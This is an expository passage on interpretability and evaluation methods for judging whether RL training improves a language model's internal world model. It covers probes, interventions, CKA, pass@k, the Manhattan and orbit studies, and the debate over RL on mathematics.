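Researchers test whether a model uses a representation through causal intervention, which means changing the activity and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-Neo, a small pretrained model, which country a city is in. They adjusted the activity at the city's name over 80 small steps so that a probe's reading moved either towards the true location or away from it. Moving it away cut accuracy to nearly zero, while moving it closer raised accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points.

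The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, since pushing activity far enough from its normal range could break almost any ability. A targeted change is more convincing. When Chen and colleagues moved Tokyo's activity towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, a country classifier trained on the model's last layer gave higher scores to Argentina and Brazil and lower ones to Japan and China, though its top answer stayed the same. Random noise had no effect on accuracy in that set-up. The tiny gain from better coordinates suggests that a more accurate map may hardly improve performance on a task that needs only the country.

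Interventions have worked for other properties. Gurnee and Tegmark fixed a single neuron in Llama-2-7B at different values, which changed the decade in which the model placed a song, a film and a book. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) shifted the encoded positions of objects and found that the model's answers about their directions tended to change accordingly. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* obtained similar results outside language models, in two learned simulators of Atari games.

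But a representation can influence one task without serving others. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) read spatial variables from language models with an R² of up to about 0.4, and showed that altering the activity in middle layers changed the models' answers. But the representations were fragile and not shared across tasks, which is a significant shortcoming under the definition of a world model used here.

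A good test of the distance model would be to move Kampala 1,000 km east on its internal map. The model's estimates of Kampala's distance to other cities should change, and it should now place Kampala east of Nairobi instead of west. If the distances change but the compass direction doesn't, the two tasks probably don't share a map.

Interventions also help separate important changes from incidental ones. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) applied SFT to four models on sentiment classification, translation and question answering. They estimated how much each internal connection contributed to the answers, and checked the estimates by replacing the contributions of selected connections. The layers that changed most during training were generally not the ones that mattered most for the task.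 If RL changed layer 20 of the distance model most, that would be a poor reason to look for the map there.

### Comparing whole representations

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the activity in a layer at once, without looking for any particular property. We run the same n texts through the model before and after training and record the activity in matrices X and Y, with one row per text. After subtracting each column's mean, we compute

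CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In effect, CKA measures whether the two models treat the same texts as similar to one another. It runs from 0 to 1, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) notes that rotating the activity or multiplying it all by a constant leaves the score unchanged. If training merely rotated the distance model's code for location along with everything else, CKA would stay at 1.

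A simple check is to shuffle the rows of one matrix so that the texts no longer match. When *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) did this for two layers of a robot-control model, the score fell from 0.79 to 0.02.

RL seems to change these scores very little. *PRISM* (2026) compared three language models before and after RL on encyclopaedia text, web text and mathematics problems, and found a CKA above 0.998 at every layer. Shenfeld and colleagues used a variant of CKA that counts only texts that are close neighbours in both models, and measured a similarity to the original model of 0.94 after RL and 0.56 after SFT. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) excluded models trained by RL alone from its main experiment because their activity had barely changed, with a cosine similarity to the original of at least 0.9998.

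However, CKA can stay high even when the map changes a lot. Suppose a layer's activity varies along ten independent directions with a variance of 10 each, and encodes latitude and longitude along two more with a variance of 1 each. If training replaced the latitude and longitude values with unrelated numbers and left everything else alone, CKA would still be 1,000/1,002, or 0.998, because the map accounted for only 2% of the variance. A probe would detect that the map was gone.

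### Splitting activity into features

A sparse autoencoder offers a way to look for changes that nobody thought to probe for. It rests on the idea, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) develops mathematically, that a model's activity on a text x is a weighted sum

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ is a fixed direction, and zᵢ(x) is the strength of its feature in that text. The autoencoder is a small network that learns the directions by reconstructing recorded activity using only a few features at a time. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is strongest and give it a name, such as "places in East Africa".

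Researchers choose the number of features, and the names they give them are interpretations. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features, and predicts that large enough ones can recover both a broad feature and the narrower ones it covers. For example, a small autoencoder might have a single feature for East Africa, while a larger one also has features for Uganda and Kenya.

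Two autoencoders trained separately, on the model before and after RL, may divide up the activity differently even if the model has changed little. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by using one fixed autoencoder to follow features through training on mathematics. But a fixed autoencoder has no entry for a feature that first appears during training, and researchers need to check that it still fits the trained model. Tsatsos describes work by Kissane and colleagues in which an autoencoder trained on the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version, but the transfer went badly for a small Gemma model. A crosscoder, which learns one set of features from both models together, can identify the features that only one of them has.

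### Comparing a model before and after RL

A sound comparison should use the same cities, prompts and layers for both models, and include some cities that never appeared in RL training. It should record activity both when the model reads the city's name alone and when it answers a distance question. If the coordinates are easier to read after RL only while the model is answering, RL is more likely to have improved the model's recall than its map.

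Researchers should then use two probes. They fit the first on the original model and apply it unchanged to the trained model, to test whether the original encoding still works. They fit the second from scratch on the trained model, to test how much a simple probe can now read.

Tsatsos ran this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests. The study covered four base models, each with two successors, one trained by SFT on long reasoning examples and one instruction-tuned. In the successors, the direction that separates safe from unsafe prompts was rotated by 17° to 35°, yet the transferred probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

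If the probe lost accuracy only through rotation by an angle θ, it would keep cos θ of the separation between the two groups, or 87% at 30°. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes kept 88% to 98%. The angle of rotation is a poor substitute for testing the probe, because a probe measures activity only along its own direction and is unaffected by movement at right angles to it. If training shifts all activity by a constant amount, a transferred probe misplaces every city by the same number of degrees. Subtracting the average activity first removes this error.

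The comparison also needs control labels for both models, and several RL runs with different random seeds. Suppose the retrained probe's error was 760 km before RL, and five runs ended at 700, 730, 740, 790 and 810 km. The average improvement is only 6 km, much smaller than the variation between runs, but a researcher who had done only the first run might have reported a better map. It is also useful to do a run that rewards only the answer's format. If the map appears to improve just as much in that run, the distance reward didn't cause the improvement.

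Finally, researchers should intervene on both models by moving a city on the internal map. The combined results suggest different readings:

| Transferred probe | Retrained probe | Effect of moving a city | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same error | Same error | Same as before RL | The map has not changed, and the gain comes from elsewhere |
| Larger error | Same error | Same, but along a new direction | The code has moved, and the information has not grown |
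| Same error | Same error | Larger than before RL | The model relies more on a map it already had |
| Smaller error | Smaller error | Answers follow the map | The map has become more accurate |
| Any | Smaller error | None | Location is easier to read, but the model does not use it for distances |

Real results will often be less clear. If both probes do worse, for example, the model may have lost information or may now encode it in a way that no linear probe can read.

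### Right answers from fractured representations

A model can also give the right answers through a tangle of separate mechanisms. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with networks that each draw a single image by turning a pixel's position into a colour. One network draws a skull and came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained a second network with the same architecture to copy the skull, using supervised training with ordinary gradient descent rather than RL.

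The two networks produced practically identical images but had different internal structures. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and changing one weight could open or close the mouth. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, and changing a weight distorted the image incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the copy's representation "fractured", because it encodes one regularity in several disconnected pieces, and "entangled", because things that should vary separately affect each other. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly.

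The evidence from language models is more limited. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but failed each time with chickens, ducks and geese in the same quantities. GPT-4 does not make this mistake. That could mean that it has one general procedure for adding, or just that its separate procedures cover more cases.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that the skull is a toy example and that gradient descent may not always produce fractured representations. They also suggest that training on many skulls might force a network to learn symmetry. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent does find well-organised solutions to such image tasks, but only for a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns. Fracturing therefore seems to depend on the architecture as well as the training method. *Unified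 Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) reports that, when trained further, well-organised networks retain more of what they learned than fractured networks that draw the same image.

A standard probe could easily miss fracturing. If the distance model handled European and African cities with separate mechanisms, a probe might still read coordinates from both and show a single map. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) argues more generally that two representations can agree on all observed data and still respond differently to an intervention, so editing the model's internal coordinates for cities in both regions would be a better test. The split might also show up in the model's answers, because RL on European pairs would then do little to improve its answers on African ones.

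## Testing knowledge through behaviour

Behavioural tests need only a model's answers, whereas probes require access to its internal activity, which many developers don't provide. To find out why the distance model's error fell, researchers have to choose questions on which the four explanations predict different results.

### New pairs and unseen cities

The simplest test measures the model's error on pairs of cities that never appeared in training. If the error falls on these pairs too, the model has done more than memorise the trained distances. However, all four explanations predict some improvement on new pairs, so this test alone does little to distinguish between them.

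Removing more from the training set makes the test more informative. If the developer leaves out only the pair Kampala and Lima, other questions about Kampala could still correct the model's estimate of where it is. Leaving out every question about Kampala removes almost all information about its location from the rewards. Any improvement on Kampala questions must then come from something general, such as better handling of units or more careful arithmetic.

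Researchers can compare the model's performance on new pairs of cities that appeared in RL training with its performance on pairs of cities that didn't, as long as the cities in both sets are equally well known and equally far apart. If the error in its distance estimates falls by 450 km for the first set and 300 km for the second, about 300 km of the improvement is general and the other 150 km is specific to the cities used in training. That extra improvement could mean the model has learned more accurately where those cities are, but it could also have learned to guess a longer distance whenever a particular city, such as Kampala, comes up.

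### Different questions about the same cities

Unlike rewordings of the distance question, compass questions can show whether training improved the model's map or recall, or only changed its units or corrected a bias. Wolfram and Schein, in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, found that gpt-4o made the same mistakes when they changed the wording or language of a prompt. But substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. A model can therefore answer many rewordings of a question consistently and still draw on different knowledge for another kind of question.

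### Contradictions between answers

If a model puts A west of B, B west of C and C west of A, no map can match all three answers. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*, Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) looked for such loops in 12 models' answers about pairs of US cities. Their score divides the number of answers that conflict with a single overall ordering by the number of pairs. GPT-4o scored 0% for both north–south and east–west, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B scored 25.5% and 82.2% respectively. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference between the two directions to negative longitudes, since many models make mistakes when comparing numbers such as −82 and −91. A model may therefore contradict itself because it compares coordinates badly, even if it has the right coordinates.

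A model can also reason correctly and then give the wrong final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a case in which Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered whether one place was south of another in 8 of 10 attempts. When the two places were swapped, it was right in only 3 of 10. In the 7 wrong answers, its reasoning was correct until the final yes or no.

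Distances allow a stricter check. Twenty cities form 190 pairs, but 37 numbers are enough to fix their relative positions on a globe. Researchers can find the positions that best fit the model's 190 estimates and measure how far the estimates differ from the distances on that map. They should first correct for any constant bias, because removing it can make the answers consistent without changing the model's underlying map. For example, if three cities lie 1,000, 1,000 and 1,900 km apart and the model underestimates each distance by 866 km, its answers are 134, 134 and 1,034 km, which cannot form a triangle.

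Consistent answers can also be false. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that places every country at the North Pole and gives each an area of one square metre.

### Strict and lenient scoring

Researchers can measure how much of an improvement comes from format by scoring the same answers twice. A strict scorer might accept only a bare number in kilometres, while a lenient one would also convert and accept "about 1,300 miles". *CodeGen* (2022) scores program outputs leniently, converting each to the expected data type and ignoring numerical differences smaller than a millionth.

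Suppose an answer counts as correct if it is within 10% of the true distance, and only the strict score also requires the requested format. If RL raises the strict score from 20% to 62% and the lenient score from 50% to 65%, then 15 points of the 42-point strict gain come from better estimates and 27 from better formatting. Researchers should set the lenient scoring rules before they see the results, because a scorer that accepts any number in a reply would reward a model for listing several guesses.

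### Pass@k

Another way to look for knowledge that a model rarely shows is to let it try repeatedly. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they sample n answers, count the number c that are correct, and estimate

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

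where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 5, that is 56 of 252 groups, so the estimate is 78%.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the simpler formula would give 67%. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the estimator, shows that the simpler formula gives values that are too low on average, while the estimator is unbiased. The values are too low because (1 − p)^k is convex, so a set of samples with unusually few correct answers lowers the result more than a set with unusually many raises it. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) adds that the samples must be independent and n reasonably large relative to k. *CodeGen*, for instance, draws 200 samples to estimate pass@k for k up to 100.

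Suppose a model is tested on 100 questions where a lucky guess is practically impossible. Before RL, it has a 5% chance per attempt of correctly answering each of 80 questions and no chance on the other 20. RL raises the 5% to 60% and leaves the other 20 questions at zero.

| Attempts per question (k) | Solved before RL | Solved after RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 48% |
| 8 | 27% | 80% |
| 64 | 77% | 80% |
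| 256 | 80% | 80% |

RL made the model 12 times as likely to succeed on its first attempt, but didn't enable it to answer any question it could never answer before. If RL had made five of the 80 questions impossible, the new model's curve would level off at 75%, and the original model would overtake it at around 54 attempts. Much of the dispute about RL on mathematics concerns curves like these.

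Lucky guesses can also make the two models' pass@k curves meet. On a compass question with four options, random guessing has a 25% chance of being right in one attempt and a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16. Even if each guess has only a 1% chance of being right, the chance of at least one correct answer in 256 attempts is 92%. Researchers should therefore compare both models with a pure guesser at the same k, or check the reasoning behind the correct answers. For distance estimates, pass@k is nearly useless at large k, because a model whose guesses vary widely will eventually produce one close to the truth.

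Pass@k also doesn't measure reliability. Before RL, the model in the table can solve 80 questions, but a user who asks each question once gets four correct answers. More attempts help only if the user can pick out the correct one. Choosing the most common answer works after RL, when 60% of attempts are correct. Before RL, if 5% of attempts gave the correct answer and 30% gave the same wrong one, extra attempts would make the user more likely to choose the wrong answer.

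### Controls

The easiest control is to give the original model a better prompt that specifies which unit to use and includes a few solved examples. Suppose training reduces the model's error from 1,000 to 500 km. If the better prompt alone reduces it to 550 km, most of the improvement needs no new knowledge. If none of the prompts researchers try helps, it is less likely that training only elicited knowledge the model already had, but someone may still find a prompt that works.

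A second control repeats the RL run with random rewards, or with rewards for wrong answers. Random rewards contain no information about distances, so any improvement must come from what the model already knew. *Mirage or Method?* reports that many surprising results of this kind occur only when the model already performs well on the task, as measured by pass@k, while standard RL works in more settings. Researchers therefore need to run this control on the model and task they are studying.

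Comparing RL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same questions helps show whether RL itself made the difference. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics with GRPO, an RL algorithm, and trained two other copies with SFT on correct solutions written by a larger model. They tested the models on four benchmarks that require little reasoning, such as answering conversational questions and following instructions. The average score rose from 45.7% to 53.2% after RL, but fell to 21.1% and 29.0% in the two SFT copies.

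It's hard to attribute these differences to knowledge. One SFT model scored only 1.7% on the conversational questions, so low that the scorer probably missed many of its answers. The original model scored only 10%, so part of RL's gain may also have come from format. The SFT models were also trained on another model's text, so SFT on a model's own correct answers would be a closer comparison.

### A street map of Manhattan

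Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe one of the most demanding behavioural tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers from scratch, without RL, to predict the next turn on routes through Manhattan. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The true map has 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets.

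The researchers built one training set of shortest routes, one of shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and one of random walks. No test pair of origin and destination appeared in training, yet the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, but this is weak evidence that they had learned a map. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect Four to show why. The grid is 1,000 rows high, and play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

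They therefore compared longer continuations, counting a continuation as allowed if the model gives every turn in it a probability above 1%. Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow exactly the same continuations, and the compression score measures how well the model follows this rule. Different situations should allow different continuations. Distinction recall is the share of real differences that the model reproduces, and distinction precision is the share of the model's differences that are real.

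| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | about 100% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with changed street lengths | about 100% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | about 100% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from routes generated by the random-walk model. The map contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they reconstructed a map from correct routes with random errors added at the model's error rate, and this map looked much more like Manhattan.

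The models also coped badly with detours. Replacing 10% of the shortest-route model's turns with random legal ones cut its share of valid routes from 99% to 8%. But the random-walk model still produced valid routes 74% of the time with 75% of its turns replaced. Language models had similar trouble with logic puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that fully specified the seating, but its compression score was only 0.21.

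*World Modeling in Transformers* disputes the conclusion for the random-walk model. The researchers could identify the current intersection from the model's internal activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they changed the encoded position to another intersection, the model usually chose the turn that was correct from there. They conclude that the model has an accurate map but sometimes fails to track its position on it. The model stores thousands of positions in overlapping directions. The signal for the true position weakens late in a long route if the destination is still far away, which almost never happened in training.

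In the compression test, the model's activity identified the correct shared intersection for all 146 pairs of routes examined, including the 94 that failed the test. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of successful detours from 63% to 72%. These results support the explanation, though many failures remained.

In the models trained on shortest routes, far fewer intersections (13% to 17%) were readable with the same accuracy, so the original conclusion largely holds for these models. A model can evidently answer poorly because its map is poor or because it uses a good map poorly, and the behavioural scores did not distinguish between these two causes.

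The training data seem to matter a lot. The model trained on changed street lengths was as large as the random-walk model but did barely better than the much smaller shortest-route model. RL also concentrates practice on a model's more successful answers, so it might teach little about the places that good routes avoid. This is speculative because none of these models received RL. The training objective matters too. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains a model to predict its next internal state, and reports a more coherent map of Manhattan on every measure.

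### Planets and the law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied what a model does when it learns a new task from limited data. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999 in systems it had not seen.

They then used SFT to teach the model to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Newton's law gives this force as

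F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. If the model already represented these quantities, it should have been able to learn the force easily. But after training on the true force at 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the strength of the force in about 9,000 systems. They then searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions in other systems. For five samples, the search produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a control, they gave a simple nearest-neighbour method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search recovered Newton's law from its predictions all five times.

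They also gave three language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) a planet's positions and ten force values, without explaining what the values were. Most of the models' predictions were poor. The test was small, with only five solar systems, and the models date from 2025.

Fine-tuning itself may have caused the failure. Vafa and colleagues examined this with the board game Othello. They gave each board position a random label, fine-tuned models on a few labelled games, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different sequences of moves that led to the same board. For a transformer, increasing the training steps from 10 to 500 lowered the score on this check only from 0.78 to 0.71, where 1 is perfect. Increasing the number of examples from 10 to 500 lowered it from 0.86 to 0.58, but raised the score for telling different boards apart from 0.36 to 0.85. The result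 therefore depends considerably on how much fine-tuning data is used.

The Othello model had also learned something useful about the board. After further training to predict which colour had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for a network without the earlier training on games. In the gravity experiment, the nearest-neighbour control shows that the task can be solved from the true state, but not that fine-tuning would succeed in a transformer that represents that state. A stronger control would fine-tune a transformer already known to represent force.

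In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to the model's design. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn which positions were close together. A linear probe of its token vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, too inaccurate for calculating forces. Liu and colleagues trained new models on continuous coordinates, adding noise to make long predictions stable.

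These models learned different things depending on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, a probe recovered the shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9. With two positions, the R² was 0.999 for the force and only about 0.9 for the orbit's shape. The model with the longer history also predicted orbits more accurately. A model can predict an orbit without Newton's law by continuing the ellipse, as Kepler did. A model that fails the force test may therefore still have a coherent model of orbits.

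Liu and colleagues used an easier setting, in which the sun's mass never changes, and tested for force with probes instead of fine-tuning. Their results explain why the original model might have failed, but they don't show that the new models would learn forces from a few examples.

### People are inconsistent too

Perfect consistency may also be too high a standard, since people don't meet it. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 language models short questions about everyday situations. People and models both knew that soup on a stove gets warmer when someone turns the stove on, but both often failed to choose "colder" when the soup was on a table instead. People answered 71% of all questions correctly. Many people in a second group of 70 repeated their mistakes when they saw the same question again, so inattention doesn't explain the errors.

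Given these results, a few contradictions are not enough to conclude that a model has no knowledge of the world. But the results don't show that it has a coherent world model either. Studdiford and Lupyan found both abstract and content-specific representations in language models, and by altering the models' activity they showed that the content-specific ones were mainly responsible for the models' human-like answers. Researchers can judge the effect of RL without setting an absolute standard by giving a model the same test before and after training. If the distance model's error halves but its bias-corrected estimates fit a single map no better than before, there is little reason to attribute the improvement to a better map.

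## Training on mathematics: format, sampling and new ability

Much of the research on what RL changes uses mathematics, because a program can check the answers. Mathematics is a slightly awkward test for world models, since a problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so a model can improve by reasoning more carefully without learning anything about the world. But it is good for distinguishing between better formatting, more frequent use of solutions the model could already produce, and the ability to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

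### Giving the original model more attempts

The main dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models before and after RL using pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The models included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. Each was compared with a published version trained with GRPO on school and competition problems, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was correct. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the original models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, which includes many physics problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems when both models had 128 attempts.

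Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
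| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

In the first 150 steps, first-attempt accuracy rose almost as much on new problems as on training problems. Over the next 300 steps, it rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so most of the later learning was specific to the training problems. Meanwhile, the share of problems that the model could solve within 256 attempts slowly fell.

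The trained models also solved few problems that the originals couldn't. On AIME 2024, a competition for strong secondary-school students, the original Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 problems when it had enough attempts. The RL version solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a sample of coding problems, where passing every test by luck is nearly impossible, the RL model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of these.

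Six RL algorithms gave similar results. Each left the model's first-attempt accuracy on new problems more than 40 points below the share the original model solved at least once in 256 attempts. Unlike RL, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on another model's solutions extended the range of problems the model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fine-tuned on solutions from the much larger DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every number of attempts. Such solutions can contain methods that never appear in the model's own samples.

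### Right answers for wrong reasons

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right answer.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its final answer were correct. It compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RL, using an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each solution several times. The original model again caught up on ordinary pass@k, but the RL model stayed well ahead on the stricter measure on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 problems are particularly good evidence because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. The advantage was much less clear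 on two easier benchmarks, and the RL model showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how a reward for the answer alone can improve the reasoning. Let p be the probability that the model's reasoning is correct. Let α be the probability that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the probability that flawed reasoning does. In a large group of answers, the average GRPO advantage is

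(1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning

−p(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose that 20% of solutions use correct reasoning, which gives the right answer 90% of the time, while flawed reasoning does so 10% of the time. Correct reasoning then gets an average advantage of +1.46 and flawed reasoning gets −0.36, although the scorer never looks at the reasoning.

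The argument requires α to be greater than β, which may not hold if the model has a bad habit that happens to produce right answers. The argument is also compatible with the view that RL only elicits existing ability, because RL can reinforce correct reasoning only if p is above zero.

Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the original models' success either. Yue and colleagues removed AIME problems that Qwen2.5-7B could occasionally answer without any reasoning, and the curves for the remaining 18 looked similar. They then read the original model's solutions to the hardest of these problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, they found at least one sound solution for five of six problems, compared with four of six for the RL version. The sample is tiny, but it shows that the original model sometimes reasoned correctly on hard problems. The automated judge could make mistakes,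 and it may have been biased towards the fuller solutions that RL tends to encourage, although Wen and colleagues checked some of its decisions by hand.

It seems fairly clear that RL made sound reasoning more frequent. A lead over the original model at 1,024 attempts is also some evidence that RL added new ability, but the original model might still succeed with more attempts.

### Longer training and outside help

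Another reply is that earlier experiments used too few training steps and only one subject. Liu, Diao and others suspected this in *ProRL*, their 2025 study of prolonged training. According to Wen and colleagues, the *ProRL* team found new reasoning patterns after RL but also acknowledged a loss in pass@k.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes a longer run, in which researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 16,000 GPU hours on 136,000 problems in mathematics, coding, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They repeatedly reset the reference model in the KL penalty so that the penalty wouldn't hold the model close to its starting point. First-attempt scores improved by 14.7% on mathematics and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These scores don't show whether the starting model could have solved the same problems with more attempts. Some of the puzzle gain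 may also come from learning the answer format, since the prompts asked for answers between special tags.

Short runs can mislead. *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that got worse at first, because a limit of 8,000 tokens forced it to shorten its reasoning, and took 1,000 to 2,000 RL steps to recover. Stopping the run after 450 steps would have shown only the decline. When the researchers doubled the limit, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps. According to Wen and colleagues, the same project reported significant improvements in pass@k for up to 1,024 attempts, with a lasting advantage on recent coding problems. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that RL never extends what a model can solve.

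A small amount of outside information may help more than extra training steps. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Ordinary RL lowered their average pass@256 by 0.5 points. In a second version, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find problems that each model could barely solve or just failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 of these problems and applied GRPO. Three rounds of this procedure raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points over the original models.

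Twenty solutions per round is very little data, so the teacher probably didn't supply much mathematical knowledge. It may have shown the models a way of working, such as trying several approaches and checking for consistency, and RL could then reinforce it on other problems. That explanation fits the earlier argument about rare answers. But the gain came from SFT and RL together, so it doesn't show that RL alone can create the missing ability.

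### Rewards that carry no information

Some models improve at mathematics even when the rewards are random. In principle, such rewards shouldn't push a model in any particular direction. If the advantage A is independent of the answer y, then

E[A ∇ log π(y | x)] = E[A] × E[∇ log π(y | x)] = 0

because both averages on the right are zero. Yet random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, as *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points. The effect largely vanished on AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

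*Mirage or Method?* compares reward signals more broadly. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Operation is a set of reasoning problems designed not to depend on prior knowledge, and SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles. The confidence reward favours answers to which the model already assigns high probability, and uses no information about which are correct.

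| Reward | Qwen, MATH-500 | Qwen, Operation | Qwen, SynLogic | Llama, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 | 32.5 |
| Correct answers | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 | 38.6 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 | 26.8 |
| Wrong answers | 57.0 | 60.8 | 0.0 | 26.4 |
| Format only | 55.3 | 37.2 | 1.5 | 31.5 |
| Confidence | 70.8 | 67.2 | 1.5 | 38.3 |

In the bottom row, training the models to be more confident in their own answers worked almost as well on MATH-500 as rewarding correct answers, so the correct rewards may not have taught either model much new mathematics. On SynLogic, training for confidence did nothing, while correct rewards raised accuracy by 41 points. This supports the researchers' conclusion that unusual rewards depend on existing ability. The SynLogic gain is more likely than the MATH-500 gain to reflect new ability, but Qwen occasionally solved SynLogic problems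 before training, so RL had some existing ability to amplify.

Researchers disagree about why random rewards work. One explanation is GRPO's limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one update. With a limit of 20%, a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, while a token at 90% could rise to 100% without reaching the limit. The limit may therefore favour what the model already tends to write. *Checking the Checkers* reports that for Qwen this includes code-style reasoning, but also that other researchers consider this effect too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that under random rewards the limit mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

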